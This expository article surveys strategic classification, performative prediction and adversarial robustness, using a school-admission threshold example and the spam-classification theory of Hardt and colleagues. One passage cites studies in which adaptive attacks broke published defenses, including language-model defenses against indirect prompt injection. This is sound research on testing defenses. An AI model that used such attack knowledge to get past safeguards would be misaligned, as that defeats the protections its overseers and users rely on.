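# Strategic Classification and Performative Prediction as Models of Attackers with Limited Goals and Costs

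## How agents respond to a classifier, and two ways to model it

Strategic classification is a branch of machine learning theory that studies people and programs that change their own measurements to get a better decision from a classifier. A classifier is a rule that takes a list of measurements, called features, and returns a label, such as "spam" or "not spam". Engineers usually fit the rule to past examples and assume that future cases will resemble them. This assumption fails when the people being classified know the rule and have something to gain from it. Performative prediction is a more general theory that covers any model whose deployment changes the data it later receives. Research on adversarial robustness, a neighboring field, makes the harsher assumption that an opponent wants the classifier to be wrong and will make any change they can to cause an error.

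The standard example is a school that admits pupils by the number of books in their parents' home. Evans, Kelley and colleagues (2010), in *Family scholarly culture and educational success*, found across 27 nations that children from homes with many books got about three more years of schooling than children from homes with none. The University of Nevada, Reno, in *Books in the home as important as parents' education level*, put the effect of 500 or more books at 3.2 years, twice the effect of the father's education. The number of books is therefore a strong predictor of schooling. But Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, pointed out that books are cheap. Parents who learn that the school counts them can buy books nobody will read, and the count then reveals little about the child.

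Economists call this Goodhart's law. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" when policymakers start using it to control what people do. The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came later. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) describes a case where predictions can stay as accurate as before. A statistician fits a linear formula to clean data, publishes it, and then applies it to people who can inflate their measurements. Suppose a measurement has weight β in the formula, and inflating it by an amount a costs ca²/2. Each person inflates by β/c, the point at which a little more would cost as much as it brings in, and every prediction comes out β²/c too high. Because the excess is the same for everyone, the statistician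 can correct for it by subtracting it from the formula's constant term. This works only if the statistician knows the cost and everyone faces the same one, and much of the later dispute in the field is about those two conditions.

The decision maker is the party that trains and deploys the classifier, here the school. An agent is a person or program that the classifier judges. Manipulation means changing one's features without changing the quality the decision maker wants to detect, while improvement changes the quality as well. In the college admissions examples in Podimata's *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), an applicant who switches schools only to rise in the class ranking has manipulated, and one who spends more hours studying has improved. Attempts to make Goodhart's law precise draw a similar distinction. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*,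 describe efforts to separate the cases where optimizing a proxy serves the intended goal from those where it does harm, and treat causality as a central question. An attacker is an agent who seeks a decision that the decision maker would count as an error. Parents of a well-prepared child may buy an attic full of books like everyone else, but they are not attackers, because the school wants to admit their child anyway.

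### The two objectives

Hardt and colleagues model the school's problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury moves first and publishes a classifier f. Contestant has features x, knows f, and may move to other features z at a price c(x, z), given by the cost function. A game in which one player commits to a move and the other then responds is a Stackelberg game. Contestant's best response is the move with the largest benefit net of cost:

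$$\Delta_f(x)=\arg\max_{z}\,\bigl[\,v\cdot\mathbf{1}\{f(z)=\text{accept}\}-c(x,z)\,\bigr]$$

Here v is the value of being accepted, and the indicator **1** equals 1 when f accepts z and 0 otherwise. If staying put is free, the formula comes down to a simple policy. An agent whom the rule already accepts does nothing. An agent whom it rejects finds the cheapest acceptable z and moves there if the price is below v. (Hardt and colleagues score acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1, so v is 2 in their paper.)

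Jury wants decisions that are right about the original x, whatever Contestant later turns it into. The strategic objective is therefore to minimize expected loss after every agent has responded:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\ell\bigl(f(\Delta_f(x)),\,y\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here y is the true label, and the expectation averages over the population. In the simplest case, the loss ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision. Accuracy measured this way is called strategic robustness. The classifier appears twice in the formula, once to judge the features and once to determine how agents change them, so any adjustment to the classifier also changes the data.

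The adversarial objective has no term for what the agent wants. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a set S of allowed perturbations. For images they take every change that alters no pixel by more than a small amount. They then minimize the expected maximum loss over that set:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\max_{\delta\in S}\;\ell\bigl(f(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

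The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the defense. If the result is close to zero, hardly any input has a permitted change that would fool the model, no matter who makes the change or why. Accuracy by this standard is called adversarial robustness. The game is zero-sum, so whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses.

In both games, the decision maker first commits to f and the opponent then responds. The games can differ in the attacker's reach, which is the set of changes it can make to an input, and in its goal, which is the set of decisions from which it gains. A theorist can relax either one without changing the other, and much confusion in comparisons of the two literatures comes from changing both at once.

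In the adversarial model, an agent's reach is S, which the modeler stipulates. In the strategic model, it is every z with c(x, z) below v. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, describe two common ways to represent this reach. One is a ball containing all feature vectors within some distance of x, and the other is a manipulation graph, in which an edge joins x to each feature vector that an agent at x could adopt. Either can be translated into the other, so a cost function and a budget may well describe the same reach. But agents in the two models use that reach differently. Rosenfeld (2024), in the conference tutorial *Strategic ML*, notes that the attacker in the adversarial literature always modifies the input and uses the whole budget, whereas a strategic agent moves only if it needs to, and then no further than necessary.

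An opponent's goal can vary while the set of allowed perturbations, S, stays fixed. In *Adversaries With Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) keep S and replace the loss in the inner maximum with a utility function for the opponent's gain when an input of true class y receives label ŷ. Someone who tampers with road signs to disrupt traffic, for example, may gain a lot from turning "stop" into "yield" and much less from another error. The usual adversary is the special case of an opponent who gains equally from every error.

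### One threshold, four kinds of opponent

A small example shows how much the goal matters. Suppose a school admits applicants based on a single score and has to choose the threshold. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and applicants at or above 0.5 are qualified. Admission is worth 1 to an applicant. Raising a score by d costs d/0.2 and doesn't change the applicant's real ability. No applicant will accept a cost above 1, so none will raise their score by more than 0.2.

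A threshold of 0.5 would make no errors if applicants' scores stayed fixed. Once applicants respond, everyone between 0.3 and 0.5 raises their score to 0.5 and gets in, so the school wrongly accepts 20% of all applicants. If the school announces 0.7 instead, an applicant at 0.49 would need to climb 0.21, at a cost of 1.05, and gives up. An applicant at 0.51 climbs 0.19, at a cost of 0.95, and gets in. The school accepts everyone who was originally above 0.5 and rejects everyone who was below it, with no errors. (An applicant at exactly 0.5 is indifferent, but a single point on a continuous scale doesn't affect the error rate.) Like Hennessy and Goodhart's statistician, the school has raised the threshold by the amount of manipulation it expects. However, qualified applicants between 0.5 and 0.7 must now bear the cost of raising their scores to get places they already deserved.

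An opponent with the same reach who wants any error at all can shift every score by up to 0.2 in either direction. Whatever the threshold, an applicant within 0.2 of it can end up on either side, and the opponent picks the wrong one. For a threshold between 0.3 and 0.7, every decision in this 0.4-wide band is an error, and every decision outside it is correct. A threshold nearer to either end produces more errors, because the rule then also makes mistakes without the opponent's help. The minimum error rate is therefore 40%.

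| Who moves, and why | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Every applicant, to be accepted | 40% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Only unqualified applicants, to be accepted | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| An opponent who wants any error | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 50% |

*Share of wrong decisions at five thresholds, with a reach of 0.2 for whoever moves.*

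The gap between 0% and 40% comes from the qualified applicants. When applicants choose for themselves, the qualified ones want the same decision as the school, so they move above the raised threshold and correct the mistake the school would otherwise have made. Ehrenberg and colleagues call such users cooperative, and Hutton and colleagues make the same point with a loss function in which strategic behavior hurts the decision maker only when the agent is unqualified. In the zero-sum game, the opponent moves the qualified applicants down instead, so a threshold of 0.7 exposes everyone from 0.5 to 0.9 to misclassification. Hardt and colleagues set zero-sum models aside for this reason, arguing that some outcomes, such as a good student's admission to a good college, should benefit both sides.

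The third row of the table shows the error rate when the unqualified applicants still manipulate but the qualified ones don't, perhaps because they don't know the rule or don't expect to need to. Every threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 then produces 20% errors, because raising the threshold rejects one more qualified applicant for each unqualified one it stops. The strategic model gets from 20% to zero by assuming that honest people respond as shrewdly as dishonest ones. That may be close to true of college applicants, but it is less obviously true of people who send ordinary email.

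One number per agent is enough to produce all four rows. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) gives each agent a preference r, the value it places on being labeled positive, which can be negative. Setting r to 0 for everyone gives ordinary classification, and setting it to 1 for everyone gives strategic classification. The adversarial problem sets r to 1 for the unqualified and −1 for the qualified, and the third row sets it to 1 for the unqualified and 0 for the qualified. Agents with a larger r will also move further to get a positive label, so goal and reach are not fully independent when reach comes from costs. If admission were worth 2, applicants could move 0.4, and the school would need a threshold of 0.9. If it were worth 3, they could move 0.6, and no threshold would separate the two groups on a scale that stops at 1. The school's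 best option would be a threshold of 1, which would still admit everyone above 0.4.

Relaxing the reach alone has a more modest effect. Halve it to 0.1, and the opponent who wants any error can still force 20%.

Vorobeychik (2023) disputes the importance of the difference in goals. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, he argues that nearly all common versions of strategic classification are mathematically identical to adversarial machine learning and differ mainly in which cost function is customary. He considers the objection that strategic agents are not trying to maximize error and finds it unconvincing for two reasons. First, maximizing error was only ever a proxy in adversarial work, though a productive one. Second, adversarial training, the standard defense, alternates between generating altered inputs and updating the model on them, which works no matter how the alterations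 are generated.

The second reason seems right, since Ehrenberg and colleagues build their own method by adapting adversarial training. The first is harder to reconcile with the table. Under the adversarial objective, every threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 gives 40% errors, so a school using that objective would have no reason to prefer one. Yet against applicants who only want to get in, the error rate falls from 40% at 0.3 to zero at 0.7. The proxy can therefore fail to distinguish good thresholds from bad ones, even if the same software can optimize either objective. Vorobeychik grants that strategic classification raises its own questions, such as what happens when places are scarce and one applicant's gain depends on what the others do. The example leaves that out, since the school has room for everyone above the threshold.

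### Where the models came from

Adversarial machine learning began in computer security, and early work modeled attackers with limited goals. In *Adversarial Classification*, Domingos (2004) described spam, fraud and intrusion detection as contests with an adversary who wants false negatives. A spammer gains when spam passes as ordinary mail, but not when ordinary mail is blocked. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, gave the attacker a linear cost function that weighted the amount of change in each feature. An attacker who wants any error became the standard model in the 2010s, after researchers found that noise invisible to humans could make an image classifier fail. Strategic classification returned to costs and limited goals through economics, with applicants in place of spammers, although Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network.

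*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces performative prediction back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast changes the economy it describes and so invalidates itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, partly answered him by showing that at least one forecast comes true after publication if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast and both lie between 0 and 1. Plotting the outcome against the forecast gives a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right, which must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast.

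*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea into machine learning. Its distribution map D assigns each model θ the data distribution that results from deploying it. The performative risk of θ is its expected loss on D(θ), and a model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest such risk. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged; a stable model and an optimal one can differ. In the school example, a fifth of all applicants are at exactly 0.5 under D(0.5), and the threshold 0.7 is performatively optimal, with a risk of zero. This does not establish whether a school that only retrains each year would reach 0.7.

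Strategic classification is a special case of this framework, in which the data change because agents best-respond to the classifier. The framework also covers other causes of change. For example, if a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip and so displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to click on it, even though nobody has gamed the prediction. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore warns against treating the theory as Goodhart's law under a new name.

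### Five positions on defense

The basic strategic model needs a good many assumptions. Rosenfeld lists more than a dozen, including that the classifier is public, that costs are fixed, uniform and known to all, that every agent wants the positive label and responds rationally, that changing the features never changes the true label, and that the game lasts one round. Proposals for defending a classifier differ in which of these they keep. Five positions cover most of the ground:

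1. Assume the worst attacker. Mądry and colleagues train against every error within reach, and need no theory of what the attacker wants.
2. Commit first against agents who weigh costs. Hardt and colleagues publish a rule that already allows for the manipulation it will provoke, as the threshold of 0.7 does.
3. Retrain until the model is stable. Perdomo and colleagues let the decision maker refit on whatever data the last model produced, and study when the process settles down.
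4. Defend against a set of plausible goals. Ehrenberg and colleagues keep the adversary's reach but train only against the goals that a real opponent might have.
5. Change what manipulation pays. The decision maker can audit what agents report, or reward features that agents can raise only by real improvement, so that fewer of them have a reason to manipulate.

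## Assuming the worst attacker

Defenders often don't know who will attack a system or what the attacker will want. A worst-case guarantee spares them from guessing, because it covers every change in the set S, whoever makes it. It also limits the average loss. Suppose each agent adds some change r(x) to its features, and r(x) always lies in S. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell\bigl(f(x+r(x)),\,y\bigr)\bigr]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\delta\in S}\ell\bigl(f(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

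The adversarial loss on the right is an upper bound on the loss that agents can cause, whatever their goals. For the school with a threshold of 0.7, the bound is 40% for any mix of ambitious applicants and saboteurs.

### The argument from security

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain the reasoning behind this approach in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Every defense needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because otherwise no experiment could show that the defense has failed. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that the defender should assume the attacker knows how the system works, apart from a small secret, such as a key, that is easy to replace. They call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack succeeds, which a list of failed attacks can't prove.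 Random testing is a weak substitute even when there is no attacker, because a system that fails once in a billion uses will pass a million random tests more than 99.9% of the time.

Attackers also adapt to the defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is complete, with knowledge of that defense and limited only by the threat model. The order matters because, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), an attacker who settles on a method first produces a fixed distribution of inputs that the defender can train on.

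Defenses have a poor record against adaptive attackers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 published defenses whose designers had already tried to test them against adaptive attacks. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 defeated defenses from leading conferences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 recent defenses for language models. Adaptive attackers beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although the designers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. According to *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), defenses meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training images looked stronger than they were, partly because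 researchers had tested them with fixed attacks.

Some developers now test their defenses adaptively. Google's report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes such tests of defenses against instructions hidden in text that a model reads. But independent tests may become rarer. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* argues that large language models cost so much to run that few researchers will have the means or the incentive to re-test other people's defenses.

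This record is strong evidence for assuming a capable, well-informed attacker, but weaker evidence for assuming one who gains from every error, since an attacker with a single goal can adapt just as well. It also doesn't count directly against strategic classification, where agents already know the classifier and choose their best response to it. The strategic model is more open to criticism for assuming that the decision maker knows what the agents' changes cost them.

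### What happens when the guess is wrong

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, study a decision maker who must choose one linear classifier and can't revise it later. They prove that for any two cost functions that weight the features even slightly differently, there is a population on which each cost permits a perfect classifier, but any classifier that is perfect under one cost is wrong half the time under the other. Testing the classifier on simulated responses won't reveal the error, because the decision maker will compute those responses from the same mistaken cost and the classifier will appear perfectly accurate.

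The proof uses a population that makes the mistake as harmful as possible, so Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also examine a milder case in which each class follows a bell curve. If the two means are four standard deviations apart and the decision maker knows the true cost, the best strategic classifier is correct 97.7% of the time. If the decision maker misjudges how far agents can move their scores by two standard deviations, their formula gives an accuracy of 75%. Mistakes about cost do the most damage for features that are easy to change, because the distance an agent can move is inversely proportional to the cost per unit. If that cost is 0.01 when the decision maker expected 0.02, the agent can move twice as far as expected.

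Deliberate caution doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the school assumes that applicants can add 0.4 to their scores, when they can only add 0.2. It sets the threshold at 0.9, and only applicants who started at 0.7 or above get in. The school wrongly rejects 20% of all applicants, as many errors as it would have made with the naive threshold of 0.5. More generally, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld explain that a classifier that relies on qualified agents to correct its mistakes fails when those agents can't move as far as expected.

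A worst-case guarantee stays true even if the school overestimates the attacker's reach, because a guarantee for a large set of changes also covers every smaller set inside it. But overestimating can make the guarantee useless. Against an attacker who can move any score by 0.4, the school can guarantee only that the threshold of 0.5 produces at most 80% errors, which is almost no information. If the school underestimates the reach, the guarantee doesn't apply to what the attacker actually does.

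### What a guarantee covers

Many published robustness figures are test results and guarantee nothing. Researchers usually run a standard set of attacks, such as the four in a package called AutoAttack, and report the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Certified accuracy, a stricter measure, is the share of inputs for which a program called a verifier proves that no permitted change causes an error. As *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, accuracy under attack can never be lower than certified accuracy, and the true worst-case figure lies between them. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that if a test uses flawed attacks, any assurance based on it may be invalid.

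The two figures can be far apart. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with each color value allowed to change by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. An adversarially trained network classified 78.16% of unaltered images correctly and 41.62% under attack, but a verifier with up to ten minutes per image could not certify any of the first 500. This doesn't mean that attacks exist for all of them, since exact verification can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Networks that De Palma trained to be easier to verify reached 35.05% certified accuracy, but classified only 55.18% of unaltered images correctly. De Palma acknowledges that methods that limit how quickly a network's output can change do better on this benchmark. The claim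 that a defender needs no theory of motives is therefore strictly true only of certified figures, because relying on any other figure also means assuming that nobody will find a better attack.

Even a certified figure holds only for the set of inputs that the attacker is assumed to be able to reach. In image research this set is usually a norm ball, which contains all inputs within a fixed distance of the original. The distance can be the largest change to any single value, as in De Palma's tests, or the straight-line distance between two lists of pixel values. Both versions assume that changes inside the ball have zero cost to the attacker and changes outside it have infinite cost.

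Researchers have often chosen the ball for reasons that have little to do with attackers. Vorobeychik observes that security and computer vision researchers favor different distance measures, apparently out of habit, and that vision researchers first adopted theirs as an easy way to make changes invisible. These measures don't match human vision well either. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but usually produces a large distance by any of them.

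Gilmer and colleagues also show what can happen outside the ball. Mądry and colleagues had trained a model to read handwritten digits, and nobody had yet broken it within its stated limit. When Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit and altered the background, leaving the digits easy to read, the model's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a random line across the image, required no knowledge of the model and typically found an error within six tries.

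### The price in ordinary accuracy

Robust models also make more mistakes than ordinary models when nobody attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard with ordinary models. The most robust models in the comparison date from 2024, as do the newest entries on the leaderboard.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any color value | 8/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 |
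| Most robust model, unaltered images | 93.6% | 75.1% | 78.8% |
| Most robust model, under attack | 75.3% | 44.8% | 62.1% |
| Best ordinary model, unaltered images | 99.5% | 96.1% | 91.0% |
| Average loss against an ordinary model of the same architecture | 7.9 points | 14.0 points | 8.5 points |

*Accuracy of robust and ordinary image classifiers, from Bunzel.*

The last row is the fairest measure of how much performance is lost by making a model robust, because the best ordinary models often have stronger architectures or more training data. It averages over all the robust models for which Bunzel found an exact match, including old ones.

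*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains how such a loss can arise. On some data, a classifier does well by combining many slightly informative features, all of which an attacker can reverse with small changes. Suppose one robust feature gives the right answer 90% of the time, and 900 fragile features each lean toward the right answer by a tenth of a standard deviation. The average of the fragile features is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift each of them by two tenths of a standard deviation can make their average wrong 99.9% of the time. A robust classifier therefore has to ignore the fragile features and accept 90% accuracy.

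The theorem shows that such data exist, but not how much of the loss on real photographs is unavoidable. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) gives some reason to think that better training can reduce that loss. It describes a version of CLIP (a model that learns from images and their captions) trained adversarially from the start on a large and varied collection. On unaltered images, this version matched or beat ordinary CLIP models. Models that received only a short round of adversarial training after their ordinary training lost much accuracy, about 50 percentage points in one test.

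Whether robustness is worth the loss of accuracy on unattacked inputs depends on how often attacks occur. In a passage of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues that gives his own view, Ian Goodfellow argues that designers should weigh accuracy with and without attacks according to the conditions they expect, and that it is usually unrealistic to assume attackers are always present or never present. By a rough calculation from Bunzel's figures, if the best ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong, the most robust model is more accurate overall once attacks exceed about 7% of inputs on CIFAR-10, 16% on ImageNet and 32% on CIFAR-100. A defender can state a worst-case guarantee without any theory of attackers, but needs at least an estimate of how often they will attack to decide whether the guarantee is worth the lost accuracy.

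### Whether attackers stay inside the ball

Gilmer and colleagues reviewed more than fifty papers on defenses against small perturbations, looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could notice, and found no convincing case. The literature's favorite example was a stop sign subtly altered to confuse a self-driving car, but a vandal can more easily knock the sign over, without knowing any machine learning. Malware authors can rewrite a program in any way that keeps it working. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers will put up with it.

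Their other objection concerns attackers who submit unaltered inputs until the classifier makes a mistake. A defense that lowers accuracy on such inputs makes this easier. In the table, the most robust ImageNet model gets 21.2% of unaltered images wrong, compared with 9% for the best ordinary model, which gives the objection some support. Goodfellow disagrees with his coauthors about how much this matters. He argues that security also depends on whether errors are easy to find, whether an attacker can repeat them, and whether the same input fools many models.

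Defenders of the norm ball largely accept that it represents real attackers poorly. Carlini and colleagues call it "highly limited" and say that passing the test doesn't imply robustness to realistic threats. They defend it by arguing that a model that fails against the small changes it allows will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. It adds that the norm ball's precision let researchers compare methods, and that the problem remains largely unsolved even in this simple form.

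The norm ball is much easier to justify as a minimal test. If researchers can't secure a model against tiny changes to pixels, there seems to be little reason to trust it against an attacker with more freedom. But a model needs to pass this test only if real attackers can make every change in the ball and would gain from the resulting errors. Carlini and colleagues themselves mention that people who defend malware detectors may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. Similarly, the school's threshold of 0.7 fails the worst-case test but works perfectly if only applicants who want to get in change their scores.

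## Committing first against agents who weigh costs

A school can do much better against ambitious applicants than against saboteurs, but only if it accounts for their response before it announces a threshold. Hardt and colleagues generalize this idea into a method in which the decision maker works out how agents would respond to each possible rule, then publishes the rule that will be most accurate after they respond. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) had already modeled a spam filter as the leader in a Stackelberg game and the sender as a follower whose cost is the squared distance by which the emails change. The game isn't zero-sum, because the spammer's profit doesn't simply equal the email provider's loss.

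Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy a weak defense against gaming, though fear of gaming is a common reason for keeping credit scoring and similar rules secret. Rules leak, outsiders can often infer them from past decisions, and regulators sometimes require disclosure. A leak does no harm if the rule stays accurate when everyone knows it. Podimata also describes work by Ghalme and colleagues that compares published rules with hidden ones and finds that publishing the rule sometimes reduces errors, since it makes the agents' response predictable. Hardt and colleagues concede that for some problems the analysis may show secrecy to be necessary.

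### The best score that Jury can hope for

In the simplest version of the game, Jury knows the distribution D of agents, the cost function c, and the true classifier h, which gives each agent's correct label. Jury's payoff is the share of agents who get the correct decision after making their best response Δ(x) to the published rule f.

Because acceptance scores +1 and rejection −1, a rejected agent moves only if the cost of moving is below 2. At a cost of exactly 2 it is indifferent, and Hardt and colleagues assume it stays where it is.

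They call Jury's highest possible payoff the strategic maximum:

$$\mathrm{OPT}_h(D,c)=\max_f\;\Pr_{x\sim D}\bigl[h(x)=f(\Delta(x))\bigr]$$

In the school example, the strategic maximum is 100%. It falls to 90% when admission is worth three times as much, because even the strictest threshold then lets in some unqualified applicants.

In practice, Jury doesn't know h or D. In the second version of the game, it gets only a sample of agents with their correct labels and must find a rule that comes close to the strategic maximum. Jury still knows the cost function and sees the sample's features as they were before anybody manipulated them. A school would therefore need records from before parents learned that it counted books.

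### Why separable costs leave a single threshold

The main theorem of Hardt and colleagues covers cost functions that they call separable:

$$c(x,y)=\max\{0,\;c_2(y)-c_1(x)\}$$

Here c₂(y) is the cost of ending up with features y, and c₁(x) is the credit an agent gets for starting with x. Often the two are the same function. A family that owns 50 books and wants 100 pays for the 50 it lacks, and a family that already owns 200 pays nothing. A spammer's cost can be lost revenue, because a message earns less without its link to the malware. Hardt and colleagues also require every agent to have some option that costs nothing. Their proof that Jury needs only one threshold goes as follows.

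Take any rule f, however complicated. An agent at x will get in if some accepted y costs it less than 2, which means that c₂(y) − c₁(x) is below 2. If any accepted y meets this condition, the cheapest one does. Let s be the price of the cheapest accepted features. The agents who get in after responding are then exactly those with

$$c_1(x)>s-2$$

This condition depends on f only through s. Jury can therefore replace f with a simpler rule that accepts y whenever c₂(y) is at least s. The lowest value of c₂ among accepted positions is still s, so the same agents are accepted and Jury's accuracy doesn't change. Since this works for every f, Jury loses no accuracy by considering only thresholds on c₂.

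Suppose a school accepts any pupil who has either 300 books at home or a brilliant essay, and books are cheaper than essay coaching. Any family that can afford the books will buy them, so the essay has no effect on who gets in. For the single score used earlier, a score of x has a price of 10x on the new scale, and admission is worth 2. A threshold of 0.7 has a price of 7, so applicants get in if their original score has a price above 7 − 2 = 5, which means a score above 0.5.

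The learning algorithm is a search along this one dimension:

1. Compute the credit c₁ of each of the m agents in the sample.
2. For each agent, take as a candidate threshold the highest available price that is no more than 2 above its credit. Add one more candidate that rejects everybody.
3. For each candidate s, predict who in the sample would get in after responding, and count the mistakes.
4. Publish the candidate with the fewest mistakes.

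There is no need to try other thresholds, because the number of mistakes changes only when the cut-off passes an agent in the sample.

Hardt and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the published rule's accuracy is within ε of the strategic maximum, as long as

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(m+1)}{m}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{8m}}\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{8}$$

The number of features doesn't appear in this bound, but the constants are large. Guaranteeing a result within 10 percentage points of the maximum with 95% confidence requires about 400,000 examples. A stronger version of the theorem lets Jury use one sample for many purposes. For example, a school board that collected data to predict grades could later use it to recruit basketball players. This version requires more examples, and how many more depends on how varied the possible targets are.

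### Why hard concepts don't matter

The theorem places no limit on how complicated the true classifier h may be. This is surprising because no known algorithm can learn some concepts from examples in a reasonable time, even when nobody manipulates anything. Hardt and colleagues explain that the agents' changes "smooth out" the difficulty.

If an intricate pattern in questionnaire answers identifies qualified pupils, but answers cost nothing to change, every applicant will supply whatever pattern the school accepts. The school therefore gains nothing by learning the true pattern. The strategic maximum already includes this loss, which is why a simple algorithm can match it.

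The guarantee is therefore only that accuracy will be close to the best possible against these agents, which may still be poor. If the features that are hard to change don't help predict who is qualified, the optimal rule accepts everybody or rejects everybody, and the algorithm will return that rule.

### From separable costs to general ones

Agents often have several ways to change their features and will use the one with the lowest cost. Hardt and colleagues extend the algorithm to this case, where an agent's cost is the minimum of k separable costs. The published rule has k thresholds, one for each cost, and accepts only features that clear all of them. An agent can change its features enough to be accepted if at least one of the k costs of doing so is low enough. The algorithm tries every combination of candidate thresholds, which is roughly m to the power k combinations for m examples,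 or a billion for 1,000 examples and three costs.

Any cost function on a finite set of feature vectors can be written as a minimum of separable costs, but the number required can be as large as the square of the number of vectors, so the extension is useful only when a few costs are enough. Hardt and colleagues suspect that the exponential growth in k is unavoidable but leave the question open.

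For general costs, they prove that computing the strategic maximum to within 1/n^η for a population of n agents is NP-hard for any constant η above zero. An efficient algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known efficient algorithm. The result holds even if Jury knows every agent's correct label and the cost is a metric, meaning that it is the same in both directions and that a detour never has a lower total cost than the direct route.

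The proof turns a famous puzzle, 3SAT, into a classification problem. A 3SAT puzzle is a list of m clauses, each offering three statements of which at least one must be true, and the task is to decide whether all the clauses can hold together. Every move in the constructed population costs either 1.5, which an agent will pay, or 2.5, which it won't. The population has four kinds of members:

- *Pair agents*, one for each pair of clauses, whom Jury wants to accept.
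- *Statement agents*, one for each statement in each clause, whom Jury wants to reject.
- *Link agents*, one for each pair of statements from different clauses that don't contradict each other. A link agent is close to the pair agent for its two clauses and to the agents for its two statements.
- *A very large group* whom Jury must reject, close to every pair agent.

Jury can't accept a pair agent's own features, because the large group would move there. It has to accept a link agent's features instead, and both the pair agent and the two nearby statement agents will move to those. Hardt and colleagues choose the numbers of agents so that this trade is worthwhile only if Jury can accept every pair agent while reusing the same m statements, one from each clause.

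With four clauses there are six pairs. Accepting all six gains 12 units, and accepting four statement agents loses 11. Accepting a fifth statement agent would lose another 2.75 and turn the net gain into a loss. So Jury can do better than rejecting everybody only if four mutually compatible statements exist, one per clause. Such statements exist only if the puzzle has a solution, so finding the best classifier would answer the puzzle.

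The theorem concerns the worst case, and its margin 1/n^η shrinks as the population grows, so it doesn't rule out a fast algorithm that always comes within, say, one percentage point of the maximum. The problem may also still be tractable for particular costs based on distance. Sundaram and colleagues study linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, under costs that depend only on the direction and length of a move. If some linear classifier makes no errors after agents respond, and every unqualified agent wants acceptance at least as much as every qualified one, they can find such a classifier in polynomial time. Equal preferences, as in the basic strategic model, meet the second condition. When preferences can vary freely, finding the classifier with the fewest errors on the sample is NP-hard, even with ordinary squared distance as the cost.

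### The experiment on review spam

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network where users post short "tips" about places. The data contain 7,076 tips, half of them spam. They kept the 15 most informative of 60 features and rescaled each to a standard deviation of 1.

Hardt and colleagues used a linear cost function with rough, hand-picked coefficients. Removing links, phone numbers or email addresses costs a spammer 1 per standard deviation, because the message then loses much of its purpose. Gaining followers also costs 1, while adding words or capital letters costs 0.1. They say they did not try to make the cost function realistic, and they designed the experiment to test how much this matters.

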